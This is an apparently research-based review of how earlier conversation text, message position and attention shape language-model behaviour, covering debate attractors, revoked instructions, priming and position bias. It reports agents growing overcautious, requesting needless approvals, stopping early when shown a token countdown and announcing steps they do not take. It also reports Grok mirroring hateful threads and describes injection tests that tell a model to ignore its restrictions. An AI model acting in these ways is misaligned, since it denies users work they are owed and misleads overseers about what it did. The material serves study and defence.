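When two models talk, each one's replies become the other's most recent text, so habits can spread between them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

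When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies ended up in a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor, whatever the topic. These attractors still appeared when neither side had a position to defend, so the debating roles didn't create them.

To measure the influence of a different partner, let s_A and s_B be the points where models A and B end up when each debates itself, and let m be the point where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

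α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A hasn't moved towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it has moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.54 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 0.59. Claude also passed on its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The models also moved sideways from the line between the two end points, by about 0.8 of the line's length, so the partners didn't simply blend.

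When two models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Some models kept their assigned positions better than others. Grok 4.1 held firmly to its supportive stance, several models moved towards neutrality, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it.

Some of this mirroring may come from confusion about who said what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) changed only how the conversation history was presented, labelling each message as the model's own or its partner's. Compared with the usual role labels, this reduced persona drift in three models and eliminated echoing between the speakers. The messages stayed in the same order, so their position can't explain the improvement.

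### Instructions that outlast their revocation

Models can also keep following a rule after the user has withdrawn it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, calls this revocation inertia. In Zhu's test, a user asks for code and requires several extra functions that do nothing, then drops one of those requirements. Qwen3 8B still wrote the unwanted function in 1% of cases when the user had started with two such requirements, 24% with five and 40% with eight.

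Two stronger models, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, made no such errors in about 600 attempts each. The test was also easy to get wrong because the model had to drop one requirement for an extra function while keeping the other, very similar ones. Qwen3 8B may have lost track of which requirement the user had cancelled.

In a separate experiment, adding a one-sentence note that the requirement no longer applied reduced the error rate from 13.5% to 8.7%. An irrelevant note of similar length had no detectable effect. Rewriting the conversation as a list of the rules still in force eliminated the error but made the model's output harder to parse.

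*StateWise* tested a different way of flagging withdrawn rules, and it made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to follow them. The model followed a withdrawn rule in 13% of cases with no list added, 15% when the prompt listed only the active rules, and 38% when the prompt listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. Listing withdrawn rules may remind a small model of them more than it discourages their use, whereas Zhu's note concerned a single requirement. In both studies, the safest approach was to leave withdrawn rules out of the summary.

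Training a model to follow rules better can make it follow withdrawn rules more often. Llama's rate of following withdrawn rules rose from 13% to 16% after training on single requests, and to 25% after training on conversations in which rules changed. It reached 25% even though, after that training, the model could correctly list the active and withdrawn rules in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rules.

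A rejected suggestion can have a similar effect, even though it never applied. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 tasks in several versions. In one, a user buying four bags considers buying two instead, then decides against it, so the total should still be for four.

| Version of the conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% |
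| User asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| User proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| User proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

The extra conversation from the clarifying questions, rather than the suggestion itself, accounts for over half of the drop in accuracy after a rejected change. But many of the new errors contained the rejected detail. Current models differed in how they responded. When the user rejected a change, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on maths problems fell from 77% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed at 65%.

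There is less evidence on whether models keep following an instruction after its task ends if no one revokes it. In the clearest case, Fraile Navarro's agent used the heartbeat code in a reply to a person in 28 of the 40 sessions without the persona in the system prompt. But it may have been copying its own earlier replies rather than following an expired instruction.

Deleting earlier text is more reliable than cancelling it with a new message. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines 14 cases in which a user had pressured a model into a wrong answer. Asking the model to start afresh fixed two, and having the user retract the claim also fixed two. Deleting the earlier conversation fixed all 14.

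### How far recency explains both errors

If models give more weight to recent text, that would explain why they follow early instructions less over time and also over-apply recent ones. As a conversation grows, the system prompt gets further from the end and loses influence to newer requests and replies. One proposed mechanism is that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as more messages arrive.

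This account fits several results. Compliance in SEQUOR recovered whenever a new rule replaced the old one, then declined again. Repeating the persona slowed its decline in the study by Leins and colleagues, and Llama 2 picked up its partner's behaviour as it lost its own.

But personas fade faster in some kinds of conversation than in others, so distance can't be all that matters. A better account is that recent text can support an old instruction as well as compete with it. When someone interviews a character, each question and answer brings the persona back into the recent context, while a series of recipe requests brings back the ordinary assistant. This would explain why the Paul persona lasted through a conversation about Paul but not through one heartbeat, and why the latest message predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis so well.

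Even this version can't explain why restoring Paul's persona in the system prompt worked. The system prompt comes before the conversation, so the restored text was among the oldest in the context, yet it overrode the more recent messages. The agent also stayed in character through 15 heartbeats when the persona was present on every turn. Claude Opus 4.5 evidently gives the system prompt weight regardless of how recent it is.

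Withdrawn rules are another exception. In Zhu's test, models still followed the cancelled rule in 23% of cases immediately after the cancellation, although a model that favoured recent text should have obeyed the cancellation. Further conversation made no detectable difference. In StateWise, compliance with active rules fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth, while the rate of following withdrawn rules stayed roughly level. Forgetting active rules and failing to drop withdrawn ones therefore seem to be separate faults, and a reminder that helps with the first may worsen the second if it repeats an outdated rule.

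Suppose a visitor to the cooking site withdraws a request for short answers. If the operator's software later reminds the model of all the visitor's earlier preferences, the model could go back to giving short answers. The software should restate only the preferences that still apply.

Newer models may need fewer reminders. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports "strong instruction retention across long, complex tasks", including runs that last several days, and calls this an improvement over Claude Opus 4.8. The guide gives no figures, and it mentions rare lapses late in long sessions, when Claude may announce a step without taking it or ask for permission it doesn't need. For agents that work unattended, Anthropic recommends a system reminder to carry on with reversible steps that follow from the original request.

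## Does earlier conversation prime later answers?

Earlier text can change a model's later answers even when that text contains no instruction. Some of the best evidence concerns the model's own replies. When a model guesses at missing details early in a conversation, it often keeps relying on those guesses after the user has supplied the facts.

### Early guesses that persist

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split requests from existing tests into pieces they call shards. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the building rate, the target and the melting rate.

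A model that answers before it is given the information about melting will probably output three hours. But 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model then has to discard its first answer, which many models failed to do.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six kinds of task included writing Python functions and database queries. GPT-4o mini played the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers didn't warn the models that the first request would be incomplete. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards, so a model could make several attempts.

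Even with these extra chances, average performance fell from 90% on complete requests to 65% on split ones. That is a relative drop of 28%, but the abstract gives an average drop of 39%, so the exact size is unclear. Performance dropped even in conversations of two turns.

Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues define aptitude as a model's performance in its best conversations, and unreliability as the gap between its best and its worst. *SeDT* (2026) summarises their results as a 16% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. With these changes, a model that scored 90 at best and 65 at worst on complete requests would score about 76 at best and 23 at worst on split ones. Such a model can often still solve the task, but its success depends heavily on how the conversation goes.

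Laban and colleagues blame long replies, premature answers, wrong assumptions and too much reliance on earlier attempts. Scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer early in the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so late. This fits their explanation, but the experiment didn't control when models answered, and those that answered early may have been weaker to begin with. A cleaner test would keep the user's messages the same and delete the model's early replies.

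Some research comes close to that test. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that software can sometimes leave out all of a model's earlier replies without making the conversation worse. It also cites evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when someone tells them where it is, so in those cases they were able to give a better answer. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, deleting the earlier conversation worked far better than asking the model to start afresh.

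Similarly, Anthropic reports that on long tasks with Claude Fable 5, separate copies of the model with a fresh context tend to find problems better than the original does when it criticises its own work. The fresh context doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the mistake.

An early guess can outweigh facts that arrive after it, so these failures don't look like a simple recency effect. According to *SeDT*, Laban and colleagues found that models give too little attention to messages in the middle of a conversation, even when these contain critical constraints. The early guess may also be recent, because a model that repeats its working in each reply keeps restating the guess near the end of the context.

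### How far the result extends

The simulated users were unusually passive. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the method to models that answer from retrieved documents, tells its simulated user to be "inherently lazy" and to reveal at most one shard at a time. A real person who read the answer "three hours" might immediately object that the snowballs are melting. Laban and colleagues nevertheless expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because their users always stayed on topic and eventually supplied enough information. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

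All 15 models are now old. Researchers are still working on the problem, but partly with old models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way for models to train themselves to handle split requests, tested on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its upper limit for a model's accuracy is the score when all the shards arrive in one message, because the information is identical. *MAIGO* (2026) describes another training method, based on cleaned-up versions of the conversation history.

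Chen and colleagues included current models in their tests, so their results are more informative about newer models. Clarifying questions from the user caused a much smaller loss, but those users had stated the whole task at the start.

An agent's earlier tool choices may also influence its later ones. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), the appropriate group of tools changes from A to B, then to C, then back to A. After the change to C, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new group but kept adding others, so C's share averaged only 34%. After the return to A, A's share was 97%. GPT-5.5 also spread its choices after the change to C. The influence of earlier choices could explain the spread, but so could reasonable caution about unfamiliar tools. The Claude figures come from only six runs.

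### Why prediction carries earlier text forward

In its initial training, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Ordinary text tends to be consistent. A comic story usually stays comic, and someone who misspells "recipe" once will probably do it again. The model therefore predicts better if it can work out what kind of text it is reading. In simplified form,

P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | kind, text) × P(kind | text)

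where the sum runs over the possible kinds of text. An hour of jokes makes "comic" a more probable kind, which makes another joke more probable even though nobody has asked for one. Later training teaches the model to answer requests and changes these probabilities, but it builds on the same predictions.

Prefilling a reply shows the effect directly. Developers could once write the first words of Claude's answer, such as "Here is the requested summary:", and the model would continue from there. Those words made a summary the most likely continuation, even though they weren't an instruction. Developers used prefills to skip introductions, force a format and get around unnecessary refusals. Starting with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic stopped supporting prefills at the end of a conversation, and it now recommends direct instructions instead.

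The same tendency lets a model learn a task from its context. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. If the cooking site's operator wants answers to end with a tip about storing leftovers, it could include three sample answers that do, and the assistant would probably add such tips to its own.

But if all three samples are about pasta and begin with "Great choice!", the assistant may copy the greeting as well, or suggest pasta too often, because the samples don't show which of their shared features matter. Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples so that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns, and to put the examples in tags that distinguish them from instructions.

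### Bad examples and stray numbers

A few bad examples in a model's context could affect its answers on other subjects. If the context contains several answers that give careless advice about food storage, the model could go on to give careless advice about food storage alone, or it could write as a generally careless author would.

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the author is generally careless. A careless author gives a bad answer half the time and a careful one 5% of the time, so each bad answer multiplies the odds of carelessness by 10. The probability rises to 9% after one bad answer, 50% after two and 91% after three. The model might then answer a question about electrical wiring carelessly too, although none of the earlier answers mentioned wiring.

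This prediction comes from a simplified model of how language models work, and the invented numbers favour it because they leave out a third possibility, an author who is careless only about food. An experiment could put bad examples from one field in the context and ask questions from another. It would need a control group with good examples of the same length. It should also include a version that labels the bad answers as mistakes to avoid, because a model that treats them as warnings should become more careful.

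An estimate can move towards a number that came up earlier, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

To test a model in the same way, an experimenter could have a visitor to the cooking site mention order number 140 in some chats and 940 in others, then ask how many grams of flour a large loaf needs. The strength of the anchoring is

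(average estimate after 940 − average estimate after 140) / (940 − 140)

If the averages were 580 and 500 grams, the result would be 0.1, meaning the estimate moved by a tenth of the difference between the order numbers. A perfect score is 0 here only because an order number is irrelevant to bread. If the visitor had instead said their last loaf took 940 grams, a higher estimate would be sensible.

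### Style that feeds on itself

A model can copy a prompt's formatting without being told to. Anthropic says that a prompt's style may influence Claude's, and that removing markdown (simple codes for headings, bullets and bold type) from the prompt can reduce the amount in the output. An operator who asks for paragraphs in a system prompt written as a bulleted list may therefore make bullets more likely in the reply.

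A model can also pick up a style from its own work. In long agent sessions, Claude Fable 5 sometimes writes to users in dense shorthand, with chains of arrows and references to reasoning they never saw. Anthropic suggests telling it to drop any labels it made up while working. The model may be continuing the style of its notes, or it may have misjudged what the user knows. It would be useful to compare these sessions with ones where the user watched every step, since shorthand would be less of a mistake there.

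When two copies of a model talk, each one reads replies that share its own habits. Ko and Geiping describe an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, philosophical discussion gave way to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's positive tone with a slightly stronger one. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the tone would be more than six times as strong after 20 replies. Ko and Geiping also cite work in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and eventually alternated between two versions.

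Their own debates show that the opening text does not keep its hold indefinitely. Copies of different models started with the same neutral statement, and their replies were similar at first but then moved apart. Ko and Geiping measured this with a separation score:

score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's end points / the model's own spread

The spread is the average squared distance of a model's end points from their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the score can't fall below 1, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places, which is better evidence of separation. It is still unclear whether feedback between the copies caused this or each model's ordinary habits outlasted the opening.

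Grok's mirroring of hateful threads in July 2025 also looks like style repetition, but its prompt included an instruction to reflect a post's tone, so priming can't be the only cause.

### A visible countdown and growing caution

In very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 occasionally trims its work, suggests a new session or offers to summarise its progress and hand over. Anthropic says this happens most often when the software around the model shows it a countdown of remaining tokens, even though the countdown contains no instructions.

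An agent that is about to run out of room in its context window should save its progress, and stopping early is an error only if there is enough room to finish. Some software automatically compresses the conversation when it gets too long. Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude about this, because Claude may otherwise wrap up its work as the limit approaches.

For Fable 5, Anthropic first recommends hiding the countdown. If the software has to show it, Anthropic suggests adding "You have ample context remaining", followed by an instruction not to stop because of the limit. This both corrects a possible misjudgement and gives an order, so its success wouldn't show which of the two was needed.

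To test why a model trims its work when shown a token countdown, an experimenter could vary only the countdown. Suppose a task needs 50,000 tokens, and the software shows 900,000 remaining in some runs, 60,000 in others and no number in the rest. If the model trims its work only at 60,000, it is probably being too careful about a real limit. If it also does so at 900,000 but not when no number is shown, the presence of a countdown is affecting it.

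Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the behaviours developers may need to manage. Agents with this problem ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work.

An agent could become more cautious through priming or by following its own notes. If it has asked for permission five times, the conversation contains five examples of it asking, which makes a sixth request a likely continuation. Or it may save a new warning after every mishap, until it has so many that it hesitates over everything. It would then be following instructions, perhaps too broadly. Starting a new conversation with the same notes would help separate the two causes, because only the caution that comes from the notes should remain.

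Developers can't always remove the earlier hesitation from a conversation. Anthropic warns that a request to Fable 5.2 may fail if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's past thinking. The company tells developers to put new instructions in the latest turn or, where available, in an added system message. The old text then stays in the context and can keep influencing the model.

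### Command, mention or quotation

An experimenter can present the same content in different forms to separate priming from instruction-following in general. On the cooking site, the content might be a 50-word limit placed just before a visitor asks how to poach an egg. The rates below are invented.

| Form | Text before the question | Answers under 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | "Our newsletter comes out every Friday." | 5% |
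| Mention | "A rival site's recipes are under 50 words." | 12% |
| Quotation | "A rival site tells its writers: 'Keep recipes under 50 words.'" | 20% |
| Command | "Keep recipes under 50 words." | 90% |

Mentioning the content raises the rate by 7 points, which is the priming effect. Quoting the order as addressed to somebody else adds another 8 points, which suggests that the model is partly obeying it anyway. Giving the model the order directly adds the remaining 70 points. All four texts should have the same chat role and position and roughly the same length, because differences in these could affect the result.

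If the operator had quoted its own style guide instead of a rival site's, a reader could reasonably have taken the quotation as a hint to give shorter answers.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* covers part of this comparison. It tests a plain mention, a ban and no mention, but it measures the model's internal activity. Applying the full comparison to finished answers would show how much of the content's influence appears in what the user reads.

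## What inside a transformer makes position matter?

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that every layer updates. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so an instruction's position can affect the answer only through attention.

### Attention and dilution

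When a layer updates a token, it gives each token j that it can read a score s_j. A formula called softmax turns these scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

The sum runs over all readable tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The score is s_j = q·k_j / √d, where the query q is a list of d numbers computed from the current token and the key k_j is a list computed from token j. The score is higher when the query and key match better. The layer then uses the weights to average a third set of lists, the values, and adds the result to the current token's state. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

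Because the attention weights add up to 1, new text takes weight away from earlier text, an effect known as dilution. Suppose the cooking site's system prompt has 200 tokens and every token gets the same score. The system prompt receives 200/400 = 50% of the attention in a 400-token context, but only 200/20,000 = 1% in a 20,000-token context.

A higher score for the instruction offsets it. If each of the P tokens in the system prompt scores b points more than the other tokens in a context of n tokens, the system prompt's share is

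share = P e^b / (P e^b + n − P)

| Score advantage b | Share in 400 tokens | Share in 2,000 tokens | Share in 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

To keep a steady share, the advantage has to grow by about 2.3 points each time the context becomes ten times longer.

Trained models can produce much larger advantages than that. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Shuyang Xiang measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The median gap was about 2 before training, and 17 to 18 in three early layers afterwards. A gap of 17 gives the highest-scoring token about 24 million times the weight of the lowest. A head can therefore overcome dilution if it has learned to pick out the instruction.

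### Why both ends of the text have an advantage

Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Information from the first token can reach every later token, either directly or through the tokens in between. This gives early text an advantage that grows with each layer.

A three-token text is enough to show this. The table gives each token's share of influence on the third token's state when all scores are equal.

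| Setting | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In the second layer, the third token reads the second token's state, half of which already comes from the first token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with attention alone, all influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for long texts with equal scores:

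influence at x = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Here x is the position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H is the number of layers. By this formula, the first tenth of a text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two and 60% after three.

Real models have dozens of layers and don't collapse onto the first token. One reason is the residual connection, which adds the result of attention to a token's old state instead of replacing that state. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer as a mixture:

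new state = (1 − λ) × old state + λ × result of attention

The last row of the table uses λ = 1/2. The third token now keeps much of its own content, the mask still increases the first token's influence, and the second token has the least influence.

Positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position, can further favour nearby text. ALiBi, a simple version, subtracts m points from a token's score for every token of distance. If m is 0.01, a token 500 places back loses 5 points, which divides its weight by about 150. Pythia and Qwen instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues show that rotary encoding can also weaken distant tokens within a layer, while the mask keeps strengthening early ones across layers.

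Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average mismatch was 0.62 for the theory with attention alone and 0.09 once they estimated λ for each layer. The predicted curves were often U-shaped, with tokens at the start and end of the input having the most influence. The theory leaves out the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. It also predicts only how much a token influences the output, not whether the model follows an instruction.

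None of these forces depends on where one message ends and the next begins. Yet in the WhoWins tests by Laddha and colleagues, models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines when both were in one message, but often followed the second when the same lines were in separate messages. Models must therefore have learned to treat the tokens that mark a new message as significant.

### "Lost in the middle"

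In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models found information less reliably in the middle of a long input than near the start or the end, a pattern that became known as "lost in the middle". The newer theory helps explain this, since the mask favours one end while residual connections and positional encoding favour the other. Herasimchyk and colleagues also cite evidence that position biases persist when a text's words are scrambled, so the text's meaning can't be the only cause.

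The underlying tendency still exists in the open models examined in 2026. Despite this uneven influence, a model can find a fact in the middle, because an attention head can read a fact from any position if it gives that fact a large enough score advantage. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model fails today. Anthropic's current advice to put long documents above the question suggests that order still affects answers, but not that models do worst with material in the middle.

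### How a prompt fades as text accumulates

Xiang's title refers to a result in physics, according to which a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it. The paper asks how much of a prompt a model retains in a similar sense. Two prompts that differ in, say, one word are each followed by the same human-written text. Since the later text is identical, any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts. The theorem limits the size δ of that difference after t tokens:

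δ(t) ≤ C P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers, and C depends on the model's weights. As t grows, dividing by t outweighs the logarithms, so the difference shrinks towards zero. The next word then depends almost entirely on the text written since the prompt.

The logarithms come from what Xiang calls relay. A later token that attends to the prompt carries some of the prompt's information, and still later tokens can get that information from it without attending to the prompt directly.

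The theorem requires that attention scores stay within fixed limits and that hidden states don't come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Xiang checked the second condition on the texts in the experiments but did not prove it for all texts. The proof doesn't cover ALiBi, whose penalties grow without limit, or models whose attention reaches back only a fixed distance.

The assumption that later text is identical matters most for conversations, where the prompt shapes the replies. An instruction to answer in French produces French replies, which then make more French likely. In a small test with three scenes, Xiang let the models write freely and trained a simple classifier on 8 or 32 tokens of their output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could identify the prompt's language with 81 to 84% accuracy, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of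 genre. This supports the earlier explanation that some personas last because recent text maintains the effect of an old instruction.

For trained models, the theorem's limit is too loose to be useful. It becomes informative only when t is far above P e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With a 30-token prompt (P = 30) and a gap of 17, P e^Δ is about 700 million tokens.

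The evidence about practical lengths comes from the measurements instead. In trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference beyond the first layers shrank roughly as 1/t^α, with α between 0.55 and 0.7. At an α of 0.6, a 64-fold increase in t leaves about 8% of the difference. In untrained versions, the difference shrank more slowly, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5. The faster loss in trained models may be sensible here, because the later text came from Wikipedia articles unrelated to the prompts, so information about the prompt would not have helped predict it.

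To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the score of each prompt token by s × ln(n / P), where n is the number of tokens so far. Setting s = 1 cancels dilution when the original scores are equal. For the cooking site's prompt in a 20,000-token context, that setting adds ln(100) = 4.6 points, the advantage in the last row of the first table. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the later text. The results below are for the last layer of trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

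| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Change in perplexity | α, placebo | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading far more than the placebo did, so general disruption can't explain the effect. Adjusting the boost separately for each head stopped the fading, but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

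### Methods that raise attention to instructions

Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax in 2024 to counter the persona drift they had measured, without retraining the model. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, the method changes it to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 50% becomes 71% and a share of 1% becomes 10%, so the relative increase is larger when the prompt's share has fallen further.

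Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on Llama 2 70B. One repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. All three methods made the model follow its system prompt more consistently but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered the score further.

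For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repetition and guidance. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later, though repetition used up much of the context. Guidance was very effective in the first round but much less so afterwards.

Xiang's boost also made the models follow instructions more often. When Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote 2,048-token outputs under a system prompt to answer only in French, the share entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% at s = 0.5. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

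But the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This resembles system-prompt bleed, because the operator wanted a story in French, not remarks about having to write in French. The test may exaggerate the problem, since it forced the model to keep writing after the story had ended, and much of the extra text was filler.

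In the eight-turn conversations described earlier, where the model could stop naturally, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% with a weak boost and to 91% with a stronger one. With only 32 conversations per setting, these gains could be due to chance. Late replies did not mention the instruction more than usual.

FocalLoRA, from 2025, changes the model's weights instead of adjusting attention each time the model runs. In *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, Shi, Wan and colleagues first compare attention on prompts with and without a conflict between system and user, to find the attention heads whose behaviour changes most. They then train only the query and key weights of those heads to increase attention to the system prompt. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these were about 1.5 million parameters, or 0.0188% of the total. They report a 35.52% improvement in compliance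 with system instructions.

FocalLoRA requires a round of training, but the model then needs no special attention formula. Because the training permanently increases the weight the model gives the system prompt, developers should also check whether system-prompt bleed increases.

All these methods except repetition need access to the model's internals, so an operator who uses a closed model through an API can't apply them.

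### How models represent roles

Attending more to the system prompt would not be enough if a model couldn't tell which text came from the operator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. The model became much better at resisting attacks in user text, but it had partly learned the shortcut of treating whatever came first as the instruction.

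In one test, the system prompt instructed the model to say whether the user's text contained a password, and the user's text included an attack meant to make the model output a different word. The model resisted every time when the password instruction came first, but less than half the time when the researchers put harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before it. In another attack, the same kind of sentences weakened the model's resistance much less when they came after the instruction.

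The meaning of the extra sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers also tried two changes that added no meaning. They inserted empty filler tokens and, in a separate test, changed only the position numbers used for positional encoding. As the instruction moved further from the start, the model again stopped treating it as an instruction. In such a model, a paragraph of company history at the top of the cooking site's system prompt could weaken every rule below it.

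Adding training examples with filler at the start reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues expected other shortcuts to appear. They got better results by leaving a gap of size d in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's text. If the system message ends at position 8, for example, the user's message starts at 9 + d instead of 9. The gap clearly marks the boundary for the model without changing the text.

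They also tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt restricted what the model could help with, and an added sentence told it to ignore those restrictions. The trained model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt. The original model refused 100% and 74%, respectively, so its refusals depended more on the source. Training had apparently made the model react to a suspicious phrase regardless of its source.

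*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) extended the *Control Illusion* test to 120,000 prompts and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B. Zeng trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states, to predict which of the conflicting rules the model would follow. The probes were accurate from about the tenth layer onwards. Conflicts between system and user also produced different patterns in the hidden states from conflicts between, say, a CEO and an intern.

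Zeng then measured how much each rule's text contributed to the first word of the reply. The system's rule contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while a rule attributed to a majority contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of cases. The two rules pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of the system–user conflicts, although the workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* reports 17%. Zeng concludes that the model detects these conflicts but has no stable way of resolving them in the system's favour.

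Zeng also tried to give the system's rule the strength of a majority's through steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs. The direction was the average hidden state in majority conflicts minus the average in system–user conflicts. Zeng reports that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already preferred, regardless of who had given it.

The evidence for this is weak. In the main example, one rule asked for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30, and steering shortened the reply whichever side had asked for brevity. A direction that simply makes replies shorter would produce the same result. Random directions also had some effect.

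Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues got clearer results with the same model in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, but a probe could identify which side would win with 97% accuracy before the model wrote its first word. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which rule was in the system message reached 80%.

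The researchers trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts, such as bulleted against numbered lists, and averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the hidden state raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, not counting broken replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%, so a direction that predicts a model's behavior well can have little effect when used to change it. The experiment covered one model and only formatting and style, and compliance did not improve in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction.

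The study also compared a rule in the system message with the same rule placed first in a shared user message. Llama followed the system version 29 points less often, while Gemma 4 31B followed it 45 points more often. Llama's result may be due to the boundary between the system and user messages, as in the WhoWins tests, rather than a tendency to disobey the operator.

### Does attention cause the behaviour or only accompany it?

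The boosting experiments show that attention to an instruction can affect obedience, but not that falling attention normally makes a persona fade. Li and colleagues noted only that the two occurred together, and they illustrated the fall with a single attention head in Llama 2 7B. The share of that head's attention going to the system prompt stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the share had fallen simply because the context was getting longer, the decline would have been smoother and unrelated to the breaks between turns.

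Attention weights are also a poor measure of what a model takes from a text. Many models give a large weight to the first token, whatever it is, but take little information from it. This pattern is called an attention sink. After training, such sinks dominated the weights that Xiang measured, so attention to the prompt no longer predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded. Attention was just as uninformative in Rana's experiment with forbidden words.

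Extra attention helped the Qwen models keep answering in French, but a constant boost worked about as well as one of the same average strength that grew with the context. This counts against a simple account based on dilution. If a shrinking share of attention were the whole problem, the growing boost should work better.

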